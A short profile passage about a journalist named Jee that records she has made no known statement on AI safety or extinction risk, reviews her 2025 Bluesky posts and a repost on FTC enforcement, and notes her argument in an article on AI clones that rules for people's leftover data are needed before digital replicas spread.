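Jee has made no known statement on AI safety or the risk of human extinction from AI. In a copy of her Bluesky feed from June to November 2025, none of her own posts discuss either subject or AI regulation. She reposted an MIT Technology Review story about weaker enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, but editors often share their colleagues' work, so the repost doesn't show that she agrees with it. Her closest known comment on regulating AI is in the clones article, where she argued that society would need new rules and norms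 for the data people leave behind, and should settle them before digital replicas become widespread.
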